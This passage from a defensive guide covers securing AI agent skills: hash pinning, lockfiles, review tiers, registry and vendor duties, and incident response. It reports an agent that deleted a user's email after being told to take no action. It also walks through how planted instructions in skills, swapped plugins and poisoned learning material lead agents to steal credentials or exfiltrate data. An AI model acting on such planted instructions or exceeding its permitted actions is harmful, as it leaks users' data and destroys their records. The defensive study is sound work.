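4. The server returns the report, and the host adds the text to the model's context.

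Now suppose the sales report contains a planted instruction to open the payroll file, and the model follows it. The host again finds read_file on the list of tools, but the payroll file is not on the read list, so the host refuses the request, records the attempt and returns an error to the model. The payroll data never enters the context.

The manifest would not stop the model from posting the summary to the wrong channel, because it permits the post_message tool but has no field for the channels it may use. The analyst could prevent this by limiting the chat token to the finance channel, or by checking the recipient before each message goes out.

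The format is only a proposal, and a manifest has no effect on a host that does not enforce it. In its March text, OWASP set a goal of having at least two major registries adopt the format. In the meantime, an administrator can use a manifest like this one as a specification and enter the same limits in the agent product's settings.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

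- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

An attacker plants an instruction in untrusted content, and the agent follows it, collects private data, and sends the data out through an outside connection. Removing the untrusted content, the access to private data, or the outside connection stops this attack. The analyst's agent has all three if an outside auditor wrote one of the reports and the agent can send messages outside the company. A hostile skill is untrusted content, so installing one can add the missing element to an agent that already has the other two.

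Deletion does not need all three. An agent can destroy files without sending anything out, and it can do so by mistake when no attacker is involved:

| Part removed | Effect on theft | Deletion that can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has nothing confidential to steal | The agent can delete any other files it can change |
| Untrusted content | The attacker has no way to give the agent instructions | The agent can misunderstand the user and delete files |
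| Outside communication | Stolen data cannot leave | A planted instruction can still tell the agent to delete files |

Willison considers outside communication the easiest part to remove, because an agent remains useful without it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. It does not prevent prompt injection, so a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong.

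The best-known case of an agent deleting data involved Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta. According to OWASP, she asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, but it deleted a large amount of email before it was stopped. OWASP mentions no attacker or stolen data, so blocking outside communication would not have helped.

An email credential that could read but not delete messages would have prevented the loss. The email service would have enforced that limit, whereas her instruction not to act was only text for the model to follow. If an agent needs to delete email, the host should require confirmation before any bulk deletion, and the company should keep a backup.

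### OpenClaw's defaults and exposure

OpenClaw is useful to many people because it can use their files, accounts and command line. Its documentation says it is set up for one trusted person, and the project describes running commands without approval as an intentional choice. That may suit someone experimenting on a spare computer, but on an office laptop, a malicious skill can use everything the agent can reach.

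In an advisory of 19 February 2026, Microsoft describes OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and says that it should not run on a standard work or personal computer. Microsoft recommends that companies evaluating it use a dedicated virtual machine or separate device, with new accounts and no sensitive data. They should also restrict outgoing connections, monitor the agent and rebuild the machine regularly, according to the advisory. Microsoft promotes its own security products in the advisory, but a company can follow most of the advice with other tools.

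The default settings that concerned Microsoft remain, but OpenClaw provides a command that shows which limits are in force. Administrators can also require a check before anyone installs a skill.

Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations outsiders could reach in early 2026 vary widely. Sources disagree over who produced the figure of 135,000, possibly because OWASP's March text cites SecurityScorecard for it and Bitdefender for a separate finding that employees were running OpenClaw on company devices. Penligent, a security vendor, says SecurityScorecard's researchers reported "tens of thousands" of exposed copies. It also cites a Hunt.io count of more than 17,500 copies exposed to one flaw.

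These counts may cover different dates and versions, and an exposed copy has not necessarily been compromised. A company should therefore quote 135,000 only as a disputed estimate. By default, OpenClaw now accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and it does not open to a network unless a login check is working.

Accepting only local connections did not protect OpenClaw users from the ClawJacked flaw. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) showed in February that a malicious website could take control of OpenClaw through a visitor's browser. OpenClaw trusted local connections too much. It did not limit password guesses from them, and it approved new devices without asking the user. The attacker could then read the user's messages and files and run commands.

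The attack did not require an installed skill, so reviewing skills would not have prevented it. A limit on password guesses and a confirmation prompt before adding a device would have made it much harder. Running OpenClaw on a separate machine with few credentials would have reduced the damage. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

Sources also disagree about the flaw's CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Oasis Security's report gives none, OWASP uses CVE-2026-28363, and Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Could Let Websites Hijack AI Agents* uses CVE-2026-25253. Penligent links CVE-2026-25253 to the flaw in Hunt.io's count, which can leak stored access tokens, so Hackread may have confused two flaws. A company that searches its records for only one of these numbers could miss an affected computer, so it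 should instead check that every copy of OpenClaw is version 2026.2.25 or later.

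## Keeping an approved skill unchanged

After a reviewer approves a skill's files, the agent may later follow different instructions because the author edited a linked web page, the publisher released an update, or the agent's software installed the wrong version. Some agents also write their own skills, which may never reach a reviewer. MCP tool descriptions can change after approval too, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

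### Pinning a skill to its contents

Pinning fixes an installed skill to one exact version, identified by a hash of its content. A company can compute one hash for a whole skill folder:

1. List every file in the folder in a fixed order, including hidden files.
2. Compute a hash of each file with SHA-256, a standard method that always produces 64 characters.
3. Combine the file names and their hashes into a single text, and hash that text.

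The final hash changes if anyone edits, renames, adds or removes a file. Nobody knows a practical way to build a different folder with the same hash. The company also needs a saved copy of the approved files to compare against, because the hash doesn't show what changed.

A version label is weaker evidence that a skill is unchanged, because a publisher can attach the same label to different code. CopilotKit's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* explains that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can move a version tag to malicious code. A commit hash, which Git computes from the code and its history, always identifies the same snapshot. In CopilotKit's audit, nearly every repository used movable tags for steps in its automated builds.

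The skill format has no lockfile, so a company has to keep its own. The lockfile should list each skill's source, its approved hash, the packages it installs and any outside documents it uses. In *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, Mend.io recommends pinning all packages and their dependencies to hashes instead of version ranges. If a skill accepts version 2.1 or later of a package, two employees who install the skill a week apart can run different code.

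A lockfile protects users only if software checks it. Before each session, the host or a separate script should recompute the hashes and block any skill that differs from the lockfile or does not appear in it. The approved folder should also be read-only, so that no skill changes during a session.

### Outside documents that change after review

The hash of a skill folder does not cover a web page that the skill tells the agent to read. AIR, a security company also known as Air Security, used this gap in an experiment it published in June 2026.

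According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR built a skill that offered to create a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill sent the agent to an outside site that AIR controlled for setup instructions. At first, the site led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those used by skills.sh, marked the skill safe.

AIR got the skill into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars and advertised it on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR changed the outside page so that agents would download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. The skill's own files had not changed, so it would still have passed a correct hash check.

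Others have confirmed much of the method. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and found the file still online in September. He found no malicious code in it, only a link to a domain that did not belong to Google. Trail of Bits had got test skills past several of the same scanners three weeks before AIR published.

The only source for the experiment's scale is AIR, which says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of all of them. It counted agents by the email addresses its script sent back, and outsiders cannot check how many of these came from repeat runs or test machines. The Hacker News notes that AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace and promoted it in the same write-up. A company can cite the experiment as proof that the method works, but should attribute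 the 26,000 figure to AIR.

A reviewer could have caught the problem by checking who owned the linked domain, since the real Stitch is on a Google domain. That check would not protect against an attacker later taking over a legitimate site.

Storing a copy of the document in the reviewed package is usually better than checking the live page's hash at every load. The agent then reads exactly the text the reviewer read, whereas a live site can show different text to different visitors. Checking the hash also causes false alarms, because a new date or banner changes it even when the instructions stay the same. A stored copy does go out of date, so someone must be responsible for renewing it. The reviewer should also follow any links inside the copy, since the linked pages can still change after approval.

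### Updates that turn a skill malicious

According to TechRadar, the attackers in the cloned-skill campaign that Zenity Labs reported in August 2026 kept their copies on skills.sh harmless until people had installed them. They then added instructions for the agent to collect passwords, cloud credentials and the keys used to log in to other computers.

Pinning would have protected anyone who had installed a harmless early version, if they reviewed the later update before accepting it, but not someone who first installed the skill after the change. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had apparently reserved for future attacks. A company that approves skills by name could therefore approve one before its contents have been written.

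The 1.7 million downloads that Zenity linked to one family of skills are total installs, not unique users. One person may install a skill on several computers, and automated systems may install it again for every job. A build server that sets up a fresh machine 200 times a day could account for 6,000 installs a month.

Even a real user who installed the skill may have lost nothing. The harmful version had to reach the user's computer, the agent had to load and follow it, and credentials had to be within reach. Zenity could not say how many people the attack harmed.

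Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but people who had already installed them still had to delete their own copies. Public copies can also remain online after a removal. In November, AIR reported a campaign that installed malware on Windows computers through supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR counted 487 public repositories still carrying the malicious files on 26 November, even though the original account was gone. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of another repository).

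Another 20 belonged to real developers and had received the malicious files through a stolen GitHub token, so blocking the original publisher would not have protected their users. Zahn reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans. Searching for the malicious files' hashes would find unmodified copies under any name, even if someone had edited the rest of the folder. This is a good reason to keep a hash for each file as well as one for the folder.

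Attackers can also take over the repository behind an established skill. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that 925 skills were hijacked this way, affecting 134,000 agents, but both figures are AIR's own. A change of repository owner should therefore trigger a new review, even if the next release looks minor.

### Plugin4Shell: when the agent ignored the pin

Pinning fails if the software never checks what it installed. In September 2026, AIR disclosed such a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

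The flaw affected plugins, which can contain skills. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed commit. The four agents requested that commit but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. The attacker's code could then use the employee's access to files and company systems.

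Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could become malicious without any action by the user. AIR estimates that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but this figure does not count successful attacks. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were unaffected.

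Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Product | Vendor's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the installed commit, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix | No fix found as of 27 September |
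| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | Users need to move to another product |

To fix this, the agent only has to identify the code it actually installed and stop if that code does not match the pin, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). Digital Matters notes that GitHub had promised in its documentation that a pinned plugin was immune to changes in its repository. A buyer who asked GitHub whether Copilot supported pinning would have received a reassuring answer. Asking a vendor to demonstrate that the product rejects a mismatched plugin is a much better test.

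AIR argues that no marketplace can fully fix the flaw, because the agent does the final installation. A company could still have reduced its exposure by installing plugins only from repositories it controlled. Comparing the installed files with its own lockfile would have revealed a swap. That comparison needs to happen before the plugin can run, since a later check may come after the theft.

Many plugins may not be pinned at all. Red Hat (2026) says Claude Code plugin updates have no version pinning or content hash, so a user who reinstalls gets whatever the publisher's main branch contains at that moment. Pinning is optional for each marketplace entry, so Red Hat's description is compatible with AIR's account of pinned plugins if it refers to entries without a pin. Administrators should therefore check each entry for a pin.

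### Project settings that took effect before consent

An agent can also take instructions from files in the project it opens. A developer who downloads a code repository may receive settings for Claude Code with it, without installing a skill or plugin. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the project, and the settings should have no effect until the developer agrees.

Two flaws broke that rule. CVE-2025-59536 allowed code in a project to run before the user accepted the trust prompt. CVE-2026-21852 allowed a project's settings to send an attacker the user's Anthropic API key, the credential used to bill the user for the model, also before the prompt was accepted. The security company Check Point's research team disclosed both flaws, and Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026) described them as critical.

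According to the public CVE records, Anthropic fixed the first flaw in Claude Code 1.0.111 and the second in 2.0.65. A company that requires at least version 2.1.179 because of Plugin4Shell also has both fixes.

Before the fixes, reading the trust prompt carefully would not have protected the user, because the harm happened before the user could answer it. Opening unfamiliar projects in a sandbox with no valuable credentials would have limited the damage from both attacks. For its own projects, a company should require a second person to approve changes to agent settings, as it does for code.

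An attack can also persist in settings after the user removes its source. Trent describes malware that added startup instructions to Claude Code's settings, where they remained after the user uninstalled the infected package. A lockfile that covers only skill folders would miss this change. Workloft's nightly scan also covers 116 agent configuration files, and Alfred and Bob report that a full scan of the company's skills and settings takes less than six minutes.

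### Skills that agents write themselves

Some agents turn completed tasks into new skills or rewrite existing ones. These skills have no outside publisher and nobody installs them, so an approval process that starts with an installation request will miss them.

A skill can be harmful even if the agent learned it from work it did correctly. Suppose the finance team asks an agent three times to delete the old summary before posting a new one. The agent then writes a skill that says to delete the previous version whenever it publishes a document. Months later, it publishes a revised contract and deletes the signed original. The skill left out the condition that made the earlier deletions right.

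*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can cause this kind of overgeneralisation deliberately. The agent learned only from tasks that had been completed correctly. The attacker could influence which of these it learned from and add notes about them, but could not alter the tasks, their results or the finished skill. The paper reports an attack success rate of 95.71% in tests on three benchmarks. This rate applies to agents whose learning material an attacker can influence, so it does not show how often self-written skills go wrong in ordinary use.

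Zhang and colleagues also tried two cruder, earlier methods that put the harmful behaviour directly into the agent's experiences. These did much worse, succeeding completely in only three of 36 trials. The learning software rejected 24 attempts outright and kept only part of the behaviour in the other nine. Automatic checks of individual experiences are therefore useful, but they cannot be the only control.

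A person needs to review the finished skill and ask when each instruction should apply. The agent should save new and edited skills in a separate folder that it cannot load skills from, with a list of the tasks it learned from. The reviewer can then restore any missing conditions before adding the skill to the lockfile. The agent has to wait to use what it has learned, but a weekly review may be enough for a small team. Access to the task history also needs limits, because anyone who can choose what the agent learns from can influence its future skills.

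### One update from request to decision

Suppose a colleague releases a new version of the report-summarising skill described earlier. The reviewer fills in this record, using invented hashes that show only the first and last four characters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved version | 1.0.0 |
| Old hash | 3f9a…c21e |
| Proposed version | 1.1.0 |
| New hash | b07d…94f6 |
| Stated reason | The script reads negative amounts in brackets as positive |
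| Difference in the script | Six changed lines, which correct the error |
| Difference in SKILL.md | A new instruction to read the style guide on an outside website |
| Other files | The stored style guide is gone |
| Change in access | The skill now needs a web address that its manifest does not permit |
| Test | Totals are correct for two past reports that contain negative amounts |
| Decision | Reject 1.1.0, and ask for the script correction with the stored style guide |

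The reviewer could tell from the two hashes only that the versions differed. When she compared the new files with her saved copy, she found a change that the colleague had not mentioned. He had moved the style guide to a website, perhaps to make it easier to maintain, but whoever controls the website could now change the agent's instructions without another review.

The colleague restores the stored guide and releases version 1.1.1, with the hash e52c…07ab. The reviewer compares it with version 1.0.0 as well as the rejected version, and finds that only the six corrected lines differ from 1.0.0. She approves it and replaces the old hash in the lockfile. She keeps version 1.0.0 in case the correction causes a new problem, but marks it as faulty so nobody restores it without checking the negative amounts.

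Most reviews can be this short because the reviewer reads only what changed. A full review makes more sense when an update rewrites most of the skill or the repository has a new owner.

### When a pinned skill needs an urgent fix

While the reviewer waited for version 1.1.1, the finance team was still using a script with a known error. This is the main drawback of pinning, and it is more serious when the error is a security flaw. Pinning also freezes any outdated packages that a skill depends on.

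The ClawHub study found that new releases rarely fix outdated packages, so automatic updates would do little to solve this problem. Users who accepted every update would have received a lot of unreviewed code and very few fixes. A company can often replace an outdated package in its own copy of the skill, but it then has to test and maintain that copy.

Some fixes still cannot wait for a monthly review. A company should treat an update as urgent if it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, or one that lets outside text run commands or steal credentials through the agent. It can then follow this rule:

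1. **On the day the company learns of the flaw,** disable the skill or remove the access that an attacker would need.
2. **Before restoring the skill,** have two people read the difference between the approved version and the fixed one. If the publisher has added new features, ask for the fix alone or apply it to the company's own copy.
3. **After a short test in a sandbox,** record the new hash and release that exact version.
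4. **Within five working days,** finish the full review. If nobody does, disable the skill again.

Disabling the skill while the fix is reviewed protects users without requiring them to trust new code in a hurry. If urgent fixes could skip review, an attacker could get a malicious update through by labeling it "urgent security fix". If staff cannot do without the skill for a day, they should agree on a manual alternative in advance.

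The agent product itself needs a different rule, because it is safer to install its updates within a fixed period, such as a week, whatever the release notes contain. Anthropic released the Plugin4Shell fix in June without listing it in the release notes, and AIR did not publish the flaw until September. A company that updated Claude Code only when the notes listed a security fix could have stayed vulnerable for three months. Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates wherever the agent does not fully verify them. Administrators should check that this setting does not also stop updates to the agent, since those updates may add the missing verification.

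## Running a governance programme for skills

Pinning, scanning and sandboxing protect a company only while someone maintains them. Someone has to decide which skills staff may use, record which ones they install and remove any that turn out to be dangerous. Otherwise, according to OWASP's June draft, individual developers install skills without the security team's knowledge, and nobody has a way to withdraw one.

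### Who decides and who answers

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. For skills, this means filling four roles, though one person may hold two of them in a small company.

The skill's owner, normally the manager of the team that uses it, is responsible for justifying why the company has the skill and whether staff still need it. A reviewer reads the skill, records the checks and decides whether it meets the company's rules. The reviewer should never be the person who wrote or requested the skill. The owner of the data or system involved decides whether an agent may access it. An executive is accountable for the whole programme and signs any exception.

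The agent should have no part in deciding which actions need human approval. The agencies advise system designers or operators to make these decisions, because a planted instruction could persuade an agent that no approval is necessary.

Organisations can run this programme without creating a new department. The agencies advise them to manage agent security within their existing security framework, and OWASP recommends connecting skills to a company's existing asset register and ticketing system. A small company can start with a spreadsheet and a new type of support ticket.

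### Eight steps and a test for each

| Step | What the company does | How to test that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every installed skill | Search ten computers chosen at random. Every skill found should be on the list. |
| Named owner | Assigns each skill to a current employee | Ask the owner what the skill is for and who uses it. |
| Risk tier | Sorts skills by access and consequence | Have a second person sort a sample without seeing the first result. |
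| Approval | Lets the host load only approved skills | Try to load a harmless skill that nobody has approved. The host should refuse. |
| Logging | Records what agents do and which skills they have loaded | Perform a known action and find it in the log. |
| Periodic review | Checks whether each skill still needs its access | Count the permissions and skills that reviews have removed. |
| Revocation | Removes a skill and its credentials everywhere | Withdraw a test skill and time how long the last copy survives, including on laptops that were switched off. |
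| Incident response | Contains the harm and restores safe operation | Rehearse an incident, including new credentials and restored memory files. |

OWASP's draft recommends keeping an inventory that records each skill's name, version, hash, installation date, installer and latest scan result. The company should also list the credentials each skill uses, so that nobody has to work this out during an emergency. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that skills install silently into a folder on the user's computer and that most security teams do not know which skills are installed. Purchase records won't show free skills, so the company has to search users' computers.

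**Ownership.** In one OWASP scenario, a developer leaves the company but a skill he installed keeps running with his credentials. The company can prevent this by adding skills to its offboarding checklist. The departing employee's manager then names a new owner for the skill or removes it.

**Logging.** OWASP recommends logging file access, network calls, commands and memory changes. The agencies add that agents should be unable to alter their own logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them. In one of their scenarios, an attacker uses a trusted agent's identity, so the records look legitimate and the company notices late. Recording which skills the agent had loaded, with their hashes, narrows the search for the skill responsible, but may not identify it if several were active.

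The agencies acknowledge that agents produce long, repetitive logs that are hard to extract anything meaningful from. A small company could keep full logs for a limited period and have someone read only a few kinds of entry each week, such as refused actions, new network addresses and changes to memory files.

**Periodic review.** *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) recommends comparing each tool's permissions with its actual use, and the same comparison works for skills. If the logs show that a skill has not used its email access for six months, the owner should remove that access. An approval that expires unless renewed is safer than one that continues by default, because a forgotten skill stops working when its approval expires.

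There is little evidence of how much harm these steps prevent. OWASP supports its governance entry mainly with examples of missing governance, including a Cisco finding that only 34% of enterprises have AI-specific security controls. Cisco sells security products, and the finding doesn't show whether those enterprises suffer fewer incidents. The agencies illustrate their advice with scenarios, not measured results. A company's own tests are therefore better evidence that these steps work than its compliance with any of these documents.

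### A hypothetical company with 60 skills

In an invented example, an insurance broker with 200 staff searches for installed skills and finds 60, of which 41 are on laptops, 13 in code repositories and six inside a hosted assistant.

The security lead sorts them into three tiers:

| Tier | Access and consequence | Skills | Who approves | First review | Repeat review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent sees nothing confidential, cannot run commands or send anything out, and makes only mistakes that are easy to correct. | 34 | A reviewer | 30 minutes | Yearly, 15 minutes |
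| 2 | The agent reads confidential data but has no way to send it out, or it changes files that the company can restore. | 19 | A reviewer and the skill's owner | 3 hours | Twice a year, 30 minutes |
| 3 | The agent can send confidential data out, make payments, delete records or do something else that is hard to undo. | 7 | A reviewer, the skill's owner and the owner of the data or system | 8 hours, with a sandbox test | Four times a year, 1 hour |

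A skill belongs in the highest tier that describes any part of its use. The first round of reviews takes 130 hours, compared with 180 if every skill received a three-hour review. Repeat reviews take about 56 hours a year, not counting updates. The company can first shorten the list by disabling skills that nobody claims.

A skill's tier depends on what the agent can reach while the skill is loaded, because skills have no permissions of their own. A style guide is in tier 1 on a writing assistant but in tier 3 on an agent with access to customer records and email. The company could lower the tier by giving the writers a separate agent without that access. Adversa AI advises treating any risk level that a skill's author declares as an untrusted claim, so the security lead ignores it when assigning tiers.

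Sorting by access also fits OWASP's latest risk ranking. Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model too much access or freedom to act, rose from sixth to third in the 2026 list for LLM applications, as Constantin (2026) reports in The Next Web. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest on practitioners' judgement, so the rise is suggestive but does not measure how often agents cause harm.

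A new tool connection can move a skill from tier 1 to tier 3 even if the skill's files stay the same. The security lead therefore repeats the sorting whenever an agent receives a new credential or tool, as well as when someone requests a skill.

### One skill from request to emergency removal

An accounts clerk asks for a public skill that compares suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and emails the suppliers about differences. The agent would read confidential accounts, open documents from outsiders and email people outside the organisation, so the skill goes into tier 3.

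The accounts manager agrees to own the skill. The reviewer reads its files, runs it in a sandbox with invented invoices and finds nothing harmful. The finance director, who owns the accounting data, approves it on condition that the agent gets a read-only accounting login and can save email drafts but not send them. The skill stays in tier 3 because a malicious invoice could still influence a draft that a busy clerk then sends.

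The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases and increasing their access as operators gain experience. The clerk therefore tests the skill on one laptop for two weeks before the company installs version 2.1 on five more. The inventory records all six copies, the approved hash and the separate credentials on each laptop.

One Monday in September, the registry announces that someone stole the publisher's account and released version 2.3, which collects credentials. The company never approved that version, but the security lead checks anyway:

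1. **Find the copies.** Five laptops have the approved hash. The sixth has version 2.3, which a clerk installed 11 days earlier after turning off the hash check to fix a fault.
2. **Stop the agents.** The security lead blocks every version of the skill and shuts down the agent on all six laptops. She disconnects the sixth from the network and copies its disk before anyone cleans it.
3. **Change the credentials.** Using another computer, she cancels the accounting login, the email token and every other credential that the agent on the sixth laptop could read. She issues replacements only after the old ones have stopped working, and keeps them off that laptop.
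4. **Inspect the memory files.** With the agent still off, she opens its identity and memory files in a text editor and compares them with a backup from before version 2.3 arrived. Someone has added an instruction to send new suppliers' bank details to an outside address.
5. **Look for other changes.** She checks for new scheduled jobs, altered agent settings and other modified skills on the sixth laptop. She then searches the other five laptops and any shared agent files for the same instruction.
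6. **Establish the harm.** The logs show that the agent opened 43 supplier records during the 11 days and contacted the outside address twice. The finance director warns the suppliers, and the company's privacy adviser decides whether the law requires further notice.
7. **Restore the work.** The IT team rebuilds the sixth laptop and restores the older memory files. The other five can use version 2.1 again after a second person confirms its hash and reviews its files.

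Without the fourth step, the laptop could have received a new login and a clean skill while the agent kept sending bank details. OWASP's draft has a short incident checklist that covers isolating agents, revoking credentials, looking for spread, notifying the registry, updating detection rules and reviewing the approval process. The checklist does not include memory files, although OWASP mentions them in its advice on analysing suspicious skills. A company that adopts the checklist should add them.

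The clerk's mistake also exposed a weakness in the programme, which let ordinary users turn off the hash check. The executive should have the IT team restrict that setting to administrators, then repeat the approval test on several laptops. If the executive only disciplines the clerk, other users will still be able to turn off the check.

### Skills the customer cannot scan

The six skills inside the hosted assistant need different treatment, because the company has no folder to search and may be unable to compute their hashes. The agencies warn more generally that tools can operate outside the part of a system that its owner monitors.

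An administrator can find some of these skills in the access records that Adversa AI recommends searching. When an employee connects an assistant to her mailbox, the company's login system usually records the application, permissions and date. The administrator can list these grants, ask employees what they connected and withdraw any that nobody can explain. The list also shows hosted assistants that the company did not know its staff were using.

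Access records have two limitations. They show what the assistant can reach but not what a skill tells it to do, and two skills may share one grant. A skill that only gives instructions and needs no new access leaves no trace in these records at all. The company therefore needs the vendor's help, and should ask for the following before it signs a contract:

- a list of installed skills that administrators can export, with each skill's version and publisher
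- a setting that stops staff from adding their own skills
- logs of when the assistant loaded each skill and what it did next
- notice before a skill changes, and a way for the customer to disable it immediately

A buyer should ask a vendor to demonstrate its defences as well as promise them in writing. When Adversa AI scored 100 agents, it found that public information was not enough to verify 83% of the defences vendors claimed. Those defences may exist, but a buyer cannot rely on them without further evidence.

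If the vendor offers none of these, the company should assume that a hostile skill could use everything the assistant can reach, and assign a tier on that basis. The broker might then keep the hosted assistant away from customer records and use it only for public documents.

### Dividing the work among authors, registries and vendors

OWASP's draft assigns duties to publishers, platform operators and users. "Platform operators" covers both registries and agent vendors, which have different powers. A registry can remove a malicious skill from its listings, but only the vendor can make the agent check a hash or enforce a permission, as the Plugin4Shell flaw showed.

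| Party | What it controls | Its main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Skill author | The skill's contents | Request only necessary access, sign releases, explain what data the skill collects and fix flaws |
| Registry | Who can publish, and what users can find | Verify publishers, scan releases, accept reports, remove malicious skills and notify people who installed them |
| Agent vendor | How the agent loads and runs skills | Provide safe defaults, verify installed files, enforce permissions, keep logs and let administrators block a skill |
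| Deploying organisation | Which skills staff use, and what data and accounts agents can reach | Keep the inventory, assign tiers, approve and remove skills, and answer to customers and staff |

OWASP also expects users to install from trusted publishers, understand permissions and review their skills regularly. An employee who wants help with invoices is poorly equipped to do this. In a company, these duties belong to the reviewer and the skill's owner, while employees are responsible for using the approved catalogue and reporting anything odd.

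A company's leverage over the other three parties varies widely. A vendor that wants to renew a contract may agree to provide logs or a faster removal process. An author who gives a skill away usually has no contract with its users and may stop maintaining it at any time. The deploying organisation should therefore assume it will have to repair or replace a free skill itself, and account for that work when deciding whether to approve the skill.

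### Control at the registry or in the repository

A registry's operators can protect many users with one decision, including those without a security team. They can also notice patterns that a single company would miss, such as the mass uploads in ClawHavoc.

In *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, Mend.io argues that registries are the wrong place to enforce security. Marketplaces do not share vetting or threat information, so an attacker whose skill is blocked on one can publish it on another. The attacker can also use the skill's installation count on a lightly checked site to make it look trustworthy elsewhere.

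Mend.io prefers the organisation's code repository for governing skills. A skill's instructions, package lists and settings are all files, and repositories already have ways to review changes, require approval, pin versions and keep a history. The company sells products that do much of this work, and describes the repository as "exactly where Mend operates". It also acknowledges that its products do not fully cover all ten of OWASP's risks.

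A company should not depend on registries, but registry checks are still useful because each malicious skill a registry blocks is one that thousands of separate reviewers never have to catch. Repository checks also miss some skills. At the hypothetical broker, they would miss 47 of the 60 skills because only 13 are in code repositories. Accounts clerks and claims handlers may never use a code repository.

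The broker could move its approved skills into one repository as its private catalogue. Reviewers would record their decisions there, and each laptop's agent would refuse any skill whose hash was not on the approved list. The security lead would still follow registry announcements, because the first warning in the invoice incident came from the registry.

### What official guidance and OWASP's standards require

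| Document | Does it mention agent skills? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance, May 2026 | No, but its advice on third-party components fits them | No |
| OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10, August 2026 | Yes, throughout | No |
| OWASP's Securing Agentic Applications V2, November 2026 | Not in OWASP's published description | No |
| Agent Control Standard, donated to OWASP by September 2026 | Not in OWASP's published description | No |
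| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Yes, for the products and companies it covers |

A customer or insurer can still make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract.

The May guidance comes from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend keeping a trusted registry of third-party components and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, which the organisation should verify regularly. A company can apply both recommendations directly to skills. But the agencies do not explain how to review a component made of instructions, so a company that follows their advice exactly could check a skill's source and version without reading SKILL.md.

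Their most demanding recommendation is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The broker would have to give up its seven tier 3 skills to follow this, and many of its tier 2 skills would also be doubtful. An executive who allows such a skill should record the reason and the extra limits, since a customer may later ask why the company did not follow the advice. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the calls for minimal permissions, thorough logging and human approval of high-impact actions.

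In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, issued a request for information. OWASP describes it as formal acknowledgement that the governance of agent security is an unsolved problem for companies. The request invites comments and imposes no duties, so there is nothing for a supplier to comply with.

NIST's website also hosts *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a January presentation that recommends signed components, pinned versions and full logs. John Sotiropoulos is a board director of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, and the slides present that project's work, so a vendor that cites them as NIST guidance overstates their authority.

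OWASP published *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for developers and defenders, on 10 November 2026. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's page for the guide, it covers architecture, identity, protection while agents run, supply chains and testing. Because its scope is much broader than skills, the Agentic Skills Top 10 is still the better starting point for a skill review.

The **Agent Control Standard** defines how agent products provide hooks, which are points where separate software can inspect an action and apply a policy (OWASP GenAI Security Project, *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*). A company could then use the same rules with several agent products instead of configuring each one separately. In early September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

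The project's README, *Agent Control Standard*, also describes a bill of materials for agents, a list of components that updates as they change. This could help with hosted assistants if vendors included skills in the list. However, Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* explains that a product can implement only a small mandatory core and leave out the list. A buyer should therefore ask which parts of the standard a product supports and whether its list includes skills.

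Buyers should also check whether a product can block actions or only record them. According to the roadmap in one copy of the README, changes that would let MCP deny or modify operations won't come until version 3, two stages after the first full release. The standard is free to use, and its backers say no single company owns it, according to 01net.it's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*. One of its creators is the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents.

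### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers skills

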